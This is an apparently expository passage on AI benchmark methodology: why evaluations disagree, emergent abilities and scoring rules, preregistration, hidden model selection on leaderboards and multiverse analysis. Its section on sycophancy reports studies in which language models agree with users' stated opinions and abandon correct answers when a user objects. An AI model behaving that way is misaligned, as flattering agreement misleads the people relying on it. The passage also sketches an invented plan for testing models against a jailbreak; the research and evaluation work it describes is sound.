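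Five differences give 32 combinations of choices and 120 orders in which to swap them. A check that needs fewer results is to change each choice alone from team A's set-up, then change each one back alone from team B's, which takes ten further results. In the example, the changes from A's set-up add 4 and 2 percentage points, while those from B's remove 28 and 26. A mismatch like this shows that the choices interact, which a single sequence of swaps would miss. The analyst should also repeat one unchanged set-up a few times, because a swap doesn't explain the disagreement if it moves the score by less than the score varies between repeats.

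### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They already considered the benchmark too easy for leading models, but their aim was to compare methods rather than learn about the model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

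The Singapore, UK and US teams all tested the model on GSM8K, giving it eight worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to answer parsing and token limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, a net gain of about 83 correct answers out of 1,319 test questions.

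The institutes didn't publish how much of the gap came from parsing and how much from the token limit, and there may be no single answer, as the invented table shows. They also left a smaller gap unexplained. The corrected Singapore result is within 0.2 pp of the US result, but the UK result is 1.6 pp below it, which is about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The UK didn't use the same eight worked examples as the US and Singapore, which may explain this gap.

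The institutes deliberately took different approaches to another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
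| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |

The worked examples are the only listed difference between the UK and Singapore, so they are the most likely cause of the 4.2-point gap. The UK and the US differ in two ways, and working out how much each contributes to the 9.4-point gap would require another run, such as one with step-by-step reasoning and basic instructions.

Later exercises examined disagreements that shared code can't fix. The second, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February, compared AI evaluators with human ones and tested whether results change with the language of the test. It covered ten languages, according to an overview by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. The overview lists among the lessons that scoring is inherently subjective and translation is imperfect. A third exercise tested agents on fraud,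 cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, as described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the network was later renamed. Korea AISI's overview describes the plan for this round as more systematic, with attention to risk priorities, test design and threat modelling.

The GSM8K disagreement was mostly an error, since the score reflects a fault in the harness, not the model's ability, when the harness cuts off or misreads a correct solution. The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the UK and Singapore measured what the model does with ordinary instructions, while the US measured what it can do after someone has worked on the prompt.

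### Sudden gains in ability

The dispute over "emergent abilities" began with language models that are now far out of date, but it is still the best-known case of a scoring rule changing a conclusion about AI progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Much of the paper's evidence came from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 benchmarks that many researchers contributed to. On its arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, developers can't foresee them by testing smaller models.

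Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the answer has L tokens, and the errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

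For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Improving from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two errors from the average answer but barely changes the exact-match score, while improving from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error but raises that score by about 55 percentage points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 200 questions, a model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of scoring zero, so a weak ability will usually look like no ability.

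Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. With a per-token accuracy of 0.90, the exact-match rate could be anything from 0%, if every answer contains one error, to 90%, if all the errors fall in the same few answers. But the formula roughly matched GPT-3's results on multiplication and addition problems. The same answers showed a jump under exact match and steady improvement under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be changed to correct an answer. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

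Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Two metrics used for most results would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference.

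Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this, and their paper warns that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six of the tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which reflects the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near random. But they called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

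For the multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) objects that a smooth Brier score can miss the ability being tested. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. A model could therefore steadily improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, well before it learns to tell right options from wrong ones.

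Du and colleagues also compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The threshold remained even with continuous metrics.

Another reply is that the jump can matter even if the metric creates it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the issue as partly a question of how well a metric reflects mastery of the task. If the right answer to a sum is 1,346, an answer of 9,346 has only one wrong digit but is useless. Someone who needs correct sums gains a lot when exact match rises from 35% to 90%. The jump also matters for a cyberattack that fails if any of its ten steps fails. A forecaster, however, should track the success rate per token or per step, which gives earlier warning.

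The argument has continued. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey whose title is nearly identical to the original paper's, denies that the jumps disappear and lists tasks where it still finds them, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but reports abrupt changes in measures taken from inside small models. In October 2026 another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still described it as contested whether the jumps are sudden.

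For arithmetic and other tasks with long answers, the two teams were asking different questions. Both found gradual improvement that exact-match scores didn't show, but they disagreed about whether that improvement or the exact-match score should count as the ability. It is still unresolved whether some abilities also appear suddenly on a continuous measure that captures the task.

### Sycophancy before preference training

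A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. Many researchers blamed the preference training for sycophancy, since people tend to like agreement. But in 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that large base models were already sycophantic. In each test item, an invented person gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two answers. For example, a researcher called Alice says recent work on text generation has been remarkable, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and depended little on the amount of preference training.

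The blogger nostalgebraist found this odd, because a base model has little reason to assume that the "assistant" in a transcript agrees with the user. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023), the blogger tested OpenAI's base models on the public items about language research. The model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is neutral, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Only some of OpenAI's later instruction-trained models agreed strongly.

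Readers of the post, including one of the original paper's authors, then suggested explanations, and nostalgebraist tested two of them. One was that the Anthropic team had counted the items on which the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged that answer's probability. If a model gives the agreeing answer a 60% probability on every item, the average is 60%, while the count includes 100% of the items. But when nostalgebraist also computed the count, the results were very similar.

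The prompts also differed. Anthropic's ended with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist's left out. Restoring those words raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered that of davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%. So the wording can't explain a strong preference for agreement.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's "base" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but the author said they had received no such training. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because a commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. The subject of the questions is also an unlikely cause. The best-known chart in the original paper used political questions, but nostalgebraist notes that Perez and colleagues found the same basic trends on the questions about language research.

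Other teams have since run the same sets of items on other base models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that agreement in Google's PaLM base models rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. That supports Perez and colleagues on the effect of size. Yang and colleagues tested three newer and much smaller base models. These are the results on the questions about language research:

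| Base model | Tested by | Agreement with the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci, original ending restored | nostalgebraist | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 base | Commenter | 56.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yang and colleagues | 73.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 78.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues ended their prompts with "Answer:", had an LLM judge read each reply, and dropped replies that took no clear side. They scored about 1,390 replies per run for the models built on Llama and about 1,930 for the SmolLM3 models. If both groups answered the same questions, at least 27% of the Llama group's replies were missing. If 27% of the Llama base model's replies were missing and would have split evenly had the model been forced to choose, its rate would fall from 73.9% to about 67%. That is still well above the rates for OpenAI's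 models, so dropped replies alone probably don't account for the difference.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) cite this conflict and explain part of the wider dispute about where sycophancy comes from. They gave open models factual multiple-choice questions and introduced the user's view in two ways. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards it. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered, the three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, while the fully trained models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. A study will therefore find sycophancy in base models if it puts the user's claim in the prompt, but little if the user objects after the model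 answers.

They also show why the rate of changed answers can mislead. An answer changes only if

push ≥ lead

where the lead is how far the model favours its own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes, both in log-odds. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on two models. A model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 3 does not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage greatly increases the lead, so a trained model can look more independent than its base model without giving the user's claim any less weight.

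Neither finding explains the original conflict, because Perez et al. and nostalgebraist both put the opinion in the prompt and used the same items. That leaves the models' training as the most likely cause. One commenter suggested that a model's tendency to agree depends on its training text, since people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others. Nobody has tested this on these models. Running nostalgebraist's code on Anthropic's 2022 base models would settle the question, but those models were internal to the company. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, still lists model family and evaluation design as possible reasons why studies find different effects of size on sycophancy. The disagreement is unresolved, although the tests make the scoring statistic and the prompt's ending unlikely causes.

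## Preregistering an analysis of a public benchmark

Tracing a disagreement between two finished studies is slow, and readers can't tell from the stored answers which other analyses each team tried and dropped. With preregistration, the analyst publishes a dated plan before seeing the results, so readers can later check the paper against it. Analyses in the plan are confirmatory, and those the analyst chose after seeing the results are exploratory.

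A preregistered plan keeps the results from influencing the analyst's choices, but the choices can still be poor. Suppose Karmakar and Chatterjee had registered their original scoring rule, which read only the first character of each reply. They could have followed the plan and still reported a collapse in accuracy caused by the scoring rule rather than the models. A registration should let the analyst fix an obvious fault, as long as the paper reports the fault, the fix and the result under the original rule. Registering a single specification also doesn't show whether other defensible ones would give the same result. To check, the analyst can register a set of specifications and promise to report every result.

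### When much of the data is already public

Researchers running a drug trial can write their plan before the patients' outcomes exist. With a public benchmark, anyone can read the items, developers publish their models' scores, and the analyst has probably already used some of the models. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a released model is always available, so a researcher can run an analysis, revise it until it gives the desired result, and only then register it.

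The value of preregistering an analysis of a public benchmark depends on what the analyst has already seen. Someone who knows the items can pick a subset that suits a conclusion, and someone who has the stored answers can work out the result of any analysis before registering it. A critic who registers a new curve for METR's published horizons has already seen the points it must fit, so the registration would prove little. Fitting several curves and reporting them all would be more informative.

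A preregistered plan is worth more if some of the data are still unseen. These could be an existing model's answers in a set-up nobody has run, a future model's answers, or held-back items. Held-back items can serve this purpose only once. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalised content, treats every case its developers had examined as diagnostic only, so once they had seen the formal test set, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the same set as independent evidence.

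A researcher can write the plan after running the analysis, since a date stamp proves only that the plan existed by that date. *Frontier Lag* registered its audit and lists its deviations from the plan, but it dates the registration relative to the preprint, so readers can't tell whether the plan also came before the analysis. Vaccaro proposes having researchers attest that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes a false claim riskier but doesn't prevent one. Dated logs of every request to the model would be better evidence, although a dishonest researcher could leave some out.

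### What to write down

Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments on AI models, but it covers most of what a benchmark analysis needs. Researchers enter exact model identifiers, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access. They record prompts word for word, including system messages and worked examples. They also list settings, including the temperature, token limits, timeouts and the number of retries after a failed request.

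Researchers also name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, which specifies what result would support the hypothesis. If an LLM judge scores the answers, they register its version, its prompt, and how they will handle refusals by the judge or disagreements between judges. They decide in advance how to treat refused or malformed replies from the tested model.

The pilot history records how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't misconduct, but readers need to know, because the researchers may have kept the prompt that gave the result they expected. Vaccaro accepts deviations from the plan if researchers disclose and justify them in the paper.

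Here is an invented registration for comparing two models on HarmBench's harmful requests:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Already seen | All 400 requests and both developers' published scores. No answers from either model to this jailbreak. |
| Hypothesis | Model B gives harmful answers to a smaller share of requests than model A. |
| Models | A, version of 14 September 2026, and B, version of 2 October 2026, each through its developer's own interface, 11–13 January 2027. |
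| Prompt | The jailbreak text in the attached file, with the request at the marked place. No system prompt. One attempt per request. |
| Settings | Default temperature and reasoning effort, a limit of 8,000 tokens, no tools. |
| Judge | Version and prompt in the attached file. Two people who can't see the model's name read every flagged answer, and a third settles disagreements. They also read 100 unflagged answers from each model. |
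| Exclusions | A refusal counts as harmless. After an error or a cut-off reply we retry once, then drop that request for both models. If we drop more than 20 requests, we draw no conclusion. |
| Primary outcome | The share of requests with a confirmed harmful answer, B minus A. |
| Decision rule | B is safer against this attack if the 95% interval for the paired difference is entirely below zero, and A is safer if it is entirely above. Otherwise the test did not separate them. |
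| Pilot history | Four judge prompts and two token limits, on 50 requests from another list, with older versions of both models. |
| Exploratory | Results by category of harm. |
| Deviations | We will list each change, say whether we had seen results when we made it, and report the registered analysis beside the new one. |

If the models' results differ on a fifth of the requests, the margin of error on the gap is about ±4.4 percentage points. The analysis would probably miss a real gap of 2 points. The plan should state this, because readers may otherwise take "did not separate them" to mean that the models are equally safe.

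Even this plan doesn't cover the case where the readers find many harmful answers among those the judge passed. An analyst who finds them can then choose whichever way of handling them gives the preferred result. Another sentence in the plan would fix this, such as "If either model's 100 unflagged answers include more than five harmful ones, we draw no conclusion."

The template allows exploration, though some researchers worry that this much detail stifles it, since people have often discovered odd model behaviour by accident. An analyst who notices that B does badly on one category of harm can report it as exploratory, then register a test of that category with new requests. Plans can also include branches. One of Vaccaro's examples is to lengthen the context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and to switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%. Writing a plan still takes time, which may not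 be worth spending on a first look at a new benchmark.

### Anchoring under 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how much freedom a researcher has without a plan. It combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

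A researcher with results for nine models could truthfully report, as a robustness check, that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. But readers wouldn't know how many of the 84 possible sets of three the researcher had looked at. The claim would be much stronger if the researcher had registered the three models beforehand or reported all nine.

Of the six choices, only the outlier rule is purely a matter of analysis. The other five change the experiment, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in how strongly models anchor or how strongly questions induce anchoring. The spread therefore doesn't mean that 2,430 analysts of one dataset would disagree this much. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

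Horton and colleagues (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Others argue that sharing code is enough, because anyone can then repeat the experiment. Vaccaro replies that cheap, quick experiments make it easy to try many specifications and report only one, and that shared code reproduces only the one the researcher kept. Rerunning the experiment under varied settings is a real check, and probably a better one than a preregistered plan if somebody does it. But reviewers rarely have the time, and runs of agent benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 can be expensive.

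### Committing before the next model exists

In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to keep researchers from accessing the confirmatory data in advance. Researchers develop the whole procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails to do the same with the next.

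The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and saying when to drop a model that gives too many unusable replies.

They tested the protocol on two tasks where the effect an imaginary researcher wants to find is absent. In the first, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written ones should be zero. In the second, a model reads 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food diaries and picks the day with fewer calories. The researcher claims that a treatment between the two days reduced eating, but there was no treatment, and the second day has fewer calories in about half the pairs.

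Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on each task, including leading wording, worked examples, a high temperature and ten items per request. They counted a false result whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Their 20 models came from four companies, 14 from before they registered the study on 25 March 2026 and six from after. For each false result, they checked whether the same configuration also gave one on the next model with usable output. The first and last rows of this table are counts from their published results:

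| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False results among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False results that the next model did not repeat | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| False results that it did repeat | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Models with at least one false result | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

In the preregistered test, GPT 5.4 gave seven false results across the two tasks, and Grok 4.20, released six days after the registration, repeated one of them. However, the plan had not listed GPT 5.4 among the pilot models. If GPT 5.3 is used instead, Grok 4.20 repeated none of its five false results. The protocol looks good either way, but each comparison covers only one pair of models.

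Committing to a configuration in advance makes a false result much less likely, as the last row of the table shows. A researcher who could search all 11 configurations would have found a false result in the food diaries for 15 of the 18 models with usable output. A researcher who had to commit to a configuration that had produced a false result on the previous model would have found one about a quarter of the time. Waiting for a better model without committing to a configuration offers much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result in at least one configuration, three of them only on the food diaries.

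The claim that false results don't transfer between models has weaker support. On the food diaries, a configuration that had just given a false result gave another on the next model 27% of the time, barely more than the 24% for all configurations, so most of these false results were probably noise. A model that picked days at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. On the peer reviews, a configuration that had just given a false result gave another 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all configurations, so some configurations do seem to give false results on one model after another.

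The 53% bar is also far below the 59% needed for statistical significance with 100 pairs. Only two of the 184 food-diary results reached 59%, and neither appeared again with the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower bar to detect small shifts, and blocking was still common at most of the other bars they tried. But their study contains very few cases of a researcher obtaining a significant false result.

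Thomas and colleagues also tested a more cunning researcher, who registers either the configuration with the highest false rate on the latest model or the one that has worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of these attempts still failed on the next model. At least half failed when the researcher used only one company's models, though these figures come from small numbers. To check that the protocol doesn't also suppress real effects, they built food-diary samples in which the second day really was lower more often. Testing on the next model confirmed those effects about as often as a second measurement with the original model did.

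In benchmark research, the protocol suits general claims, such as that a certain scaffold makes models less safe, but it can't show which of two existing models is safer. The benchmark's items also stay the same, so a subset that favours the researcher's conclusion on today's models may well favour it on the next model, and that model's developer may have trained it on those items.

The quick turnover of models can disrupt an ordinary preregistered study, because a company may withdraw the named model before the study is finished. Thomas and colleagues' template has a field for what to do if a company withdraws a model family. Quick turnover helps when preregistering an analysis of a public benchmark, because someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Withdrawals still make it harder to rerun the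 study later, so Vaccaro recommends archiving every input and output.

### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer can also search over models instead of prompts, as with the 27 private variants that preceded Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Messing estimated what publishing only the best of 27 is worth there. The expected gain from noise alone is

gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z₂₇)] × σ

where each Z is an independent standard normal draw and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one variant's rating. The first factor is about 2. Messing estimated the gain by resampling 4,676 matches, a median of 163 per model, then projected it to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard. The gains are in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating scale:

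| Who decides the matches | 163 matches per model | 3,464 votes per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

A 45-point lead means winning about 56% of matches, and a 10-point lead about 51%. The 45-point estimate applies to a model with few votes, and most of the gain disappears as votes accumulate. With a single LLM judge, most of the gain remains, because more matches don't remove that judge's preference for a particular variant. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

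The developer knows how many variants it tested, but readers usually don't. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically significant. Without selection, a lead of about 1.64 standard errors is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The simplest correction for 27 variants divides the 5% by 27, which raises the required lead to about 2.90 standard errors.

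This is often too strict, because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so picking the best of them gains little. At the levels of similarity Yang and Chen consider plausible, 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't measure how similar the hidden variants are, so Yang and Chen report a curve showing how many variants a lead can survive at each level of similarity.

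They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead is convincing if the developer tested only one model, and it remains convincing for up to 11 variants under the simple correction. The limit rises to between 13 and 17 under plausible assumptions about how similar the variants are, but the lead is not convincing if the developer tested 27. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that any developer on this leaderboard tested that many.

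Hidden selection hardly matters for most of the ranking because the leads are so small. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 fail the test even if nobody selected anything, and the median lead is 0.17 standard errors. These figures treat the items as independent draws.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidate variants and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. A developer could instead pick its best variant on the public items and have the operators score it on new ones. Scoring on new items removes the advantage from lucky noise however many variants there were, so the operators don't have to trust the developer's count.

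### Whether plans work in practice

Psychology has used preregistration long enough to provide some evidence, which is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which would fit less selective reporting. But in one of the comparisons Vaccaro cites, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) found that preregistered psychology studies did not differ from similar studies without a plan in effect size or in the share of null results. The case is stronger for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found far fewer positive results in these than in ordinary papers. The agreement to publish also removes the incentive to find a positive result, so the plan alone may not explain the difference.

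Ordinary registration has a weak effect, probably in part because few people check the plans. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from several fields that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so, and that many plans are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were followed. In one survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins and colleagues offer software that finds the matching passages in a plan and a paper, has a language model compare them, and shows the quotations so that a person can check the model's verdict. Benchmark registrations could be even easier to check, because a program can compare the registered prompts and settings with those in the released logs.

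Preregistration still seems rare in AI safety, although no source gives a reliable count. Gringras, who preregistered the scaffold study, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI venues don't require it and that preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions. They also cite a survey in which researchers from other fields said preregistration added work and stress but still recommended it.

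*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) has the closest thing to a count of preregistered analyses. In a pilot for a preregistered study, a single coder checked ten alignment papers for five practices, which did not include preregistration. None of the papers cited an independent check of its main claim, and only one met the standard for transparency. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. Preregistration appears to be spreading, since *Patching the Protocol* (2026) already classifies the repairs that researchers make to preregistered plans in one kind of language-model experiment.

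## Running a multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, an analyst runs every defensible specification, or a sample of them, and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method under that name in 2016. Their version repeats an analysis on every dataset that reasonable ways of processing the raw data would produce. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed the specification curve, which plots the results of many specifications in order of size and shows the choices behind each. When they applied it to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage, the claim did not hold up.

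*One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied multiverse analysis to the fairness of a machine learning model that predicts who has public health coverage. The same model got very different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated, so a developer could make a discriminating model look fair without changing it.

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe current practice across several disciplines. For a benchmark, the steps are:

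1. State the claim and the quantity it is about.
2. List the choices and the options for each.
3. Exclude options that are indefensible or measure something else.
4. Remove combinations that cannot work.
5. Run all the remaining specifications, or a sample.
6. Plot the specification curve.
7. Find which choices drive the results.

### Deciding which specifications to include

A multiverse analysis needs a claim specific enough to determine what every specification has to measure, such as "Model A refuses fewer harmless requests than model B." "Model A is safer than model B" is too vague, because almost any safety score could bear on it. The options for each analysis choice can come from published studies, a panel of experts or independent analysts, and language models can also propose some.

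Short and colleagues call an option defensible if a researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only one used. Two defensible options may not be interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) classify alternatives as equivalent for the purpose (type E), not equivalent (type N) or uncertain (type U). The accuracy and bias scores on BBQ are both defensible but measure different things, so they are type N. A curve that mixed them would show disagreement even if each score were perfectly stable. The usual remedy is to run a separate multiverse for each score.

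Pruning to equivalent options suits an analyst testing one claim. An analyst who wants to know why published results conflict should keep every option researchers use, including the non-equivalent ones, because the mix of options may be causing the conflict.

The sorting is often a judgement call. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study that used a language model to label personality traits in German politicians' speech. The original researchers had picked the most accurate of several algorithms, which suggests that the others were inferior and should be excluded. Linde and colleagues kept a range of algorithms, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall more heavily on some parties than others. An analyst choosing LLM judges faces the same problem, and critics could object whether the analyst keeps only the most accurate judge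 or a range of them.

Some options work individually but can fail when combined. For example, a five-token output limit works with a prompt that asks for a letter but not with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Other failures appear only when the analyst runs the specification. In Linde and colleagues' 960 specifications, one language model left more than half the texts unclassified, and these texts were spread unevenly across the parties. The analyst should report such failures, because leaving them out makes the method look more reliable than it is.

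Five choices with four options each give 1,024 specifications. Gringras's preregistered scaffold study, for example, has a specification curve of 384. A random sample of 100 specifications estimates the share that favour model A to within about 10 percentage points, though it may miss an unusual combination that reverses the result. Rescoring stored answers takes little compute, so it makes sense to run every specification that only needs rescoring and sample from those that need new answers.

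Multiverse analyses need preregistration too. Without it, an analyst can leave out options that look likely to give unwanted results, and a plot of several hundred results will still look thorough.

### A worked example with 612 results

Li and colleagues set out to test whether the choice of configuration alone can change which of two models looks better. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (which tests recognition of implicit hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (which tests for stereotypes using pairs of sentences). They varied four things:

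| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Minimal, role, detailed, step-by-step |
| Decoding | Most probable token, temperature 0.3, temperature 0.7 |
| Worked examples | 0, 3, 5 |
| Scoring | Written answer, option probabilities |

Multiplying the options gives 72 combinations, but some of them make no sense. Scoring by option probabilities involves no sampling, so it goes with only one decoding setting:

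written answers: 4 × 3 × 3 = 36

option probabilities: 4 × 1 × 3 = 12

That leaves 48 configurations. CrowS-Pairs works only with option probabilities, so it has 12. The whole grid therefore has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results, each for one model on one benchmark in one configuration.

Where the model sampled its answers, each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds. Averaging is right because there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. Poldrack compared two classifiers on synthetic data with 1,000 seeds per dataset. The classifiers' average accuracies were almost identical, but either could beat the other by nearly 10 percentage points depending on the seed.

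Li and colleagues fixed the options, the exclusions and the measure of reversal in a version-stamped file. They did not register it publicly, and they chose which results to highlight after seeing them. They marked step-by-step prompting and temperature 0.7 as less standard for these benchmarks, so readers can check the results without them. Removing both leaves a standard set of 27 configurations, or nine for CrowS-Pairs.

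### How often the models changed places

For models A and B, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores strictly higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the total. Then

reversal rate = min(N₊, N₋) ÷ |C|

If A wins 30 of 48 configurations, B wins 15 and 3 are ties, the rate at which configurations contradict the more common verdict is 15/48, or 31%.

This table gives the highest rate for any pair of models on each benchmark. The last two columns show how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

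| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Option probabilities only | Standard set | Orders, all | Orders, standard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 48% | 36% | 0% | 41% | 5 | 4 |
| BBQ | 44% | 25% | 8% | 41% | 4 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 35% | 36% | 42% | 44% | 5 | 4 |
| XSTest | 29% | 36% | 17% | 33% | 6 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25% | – | 25% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

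On XSTest, each of the six possible rankings of these models appears under at least one configuration, so someone could choose a configuration that produces the ranking they prefer. One of the six appears only at temperature 0.7. CrowS-Pairs has no reversals in the standard set but still shows two rankings, because Li and colleagues broke ties alphabetically.

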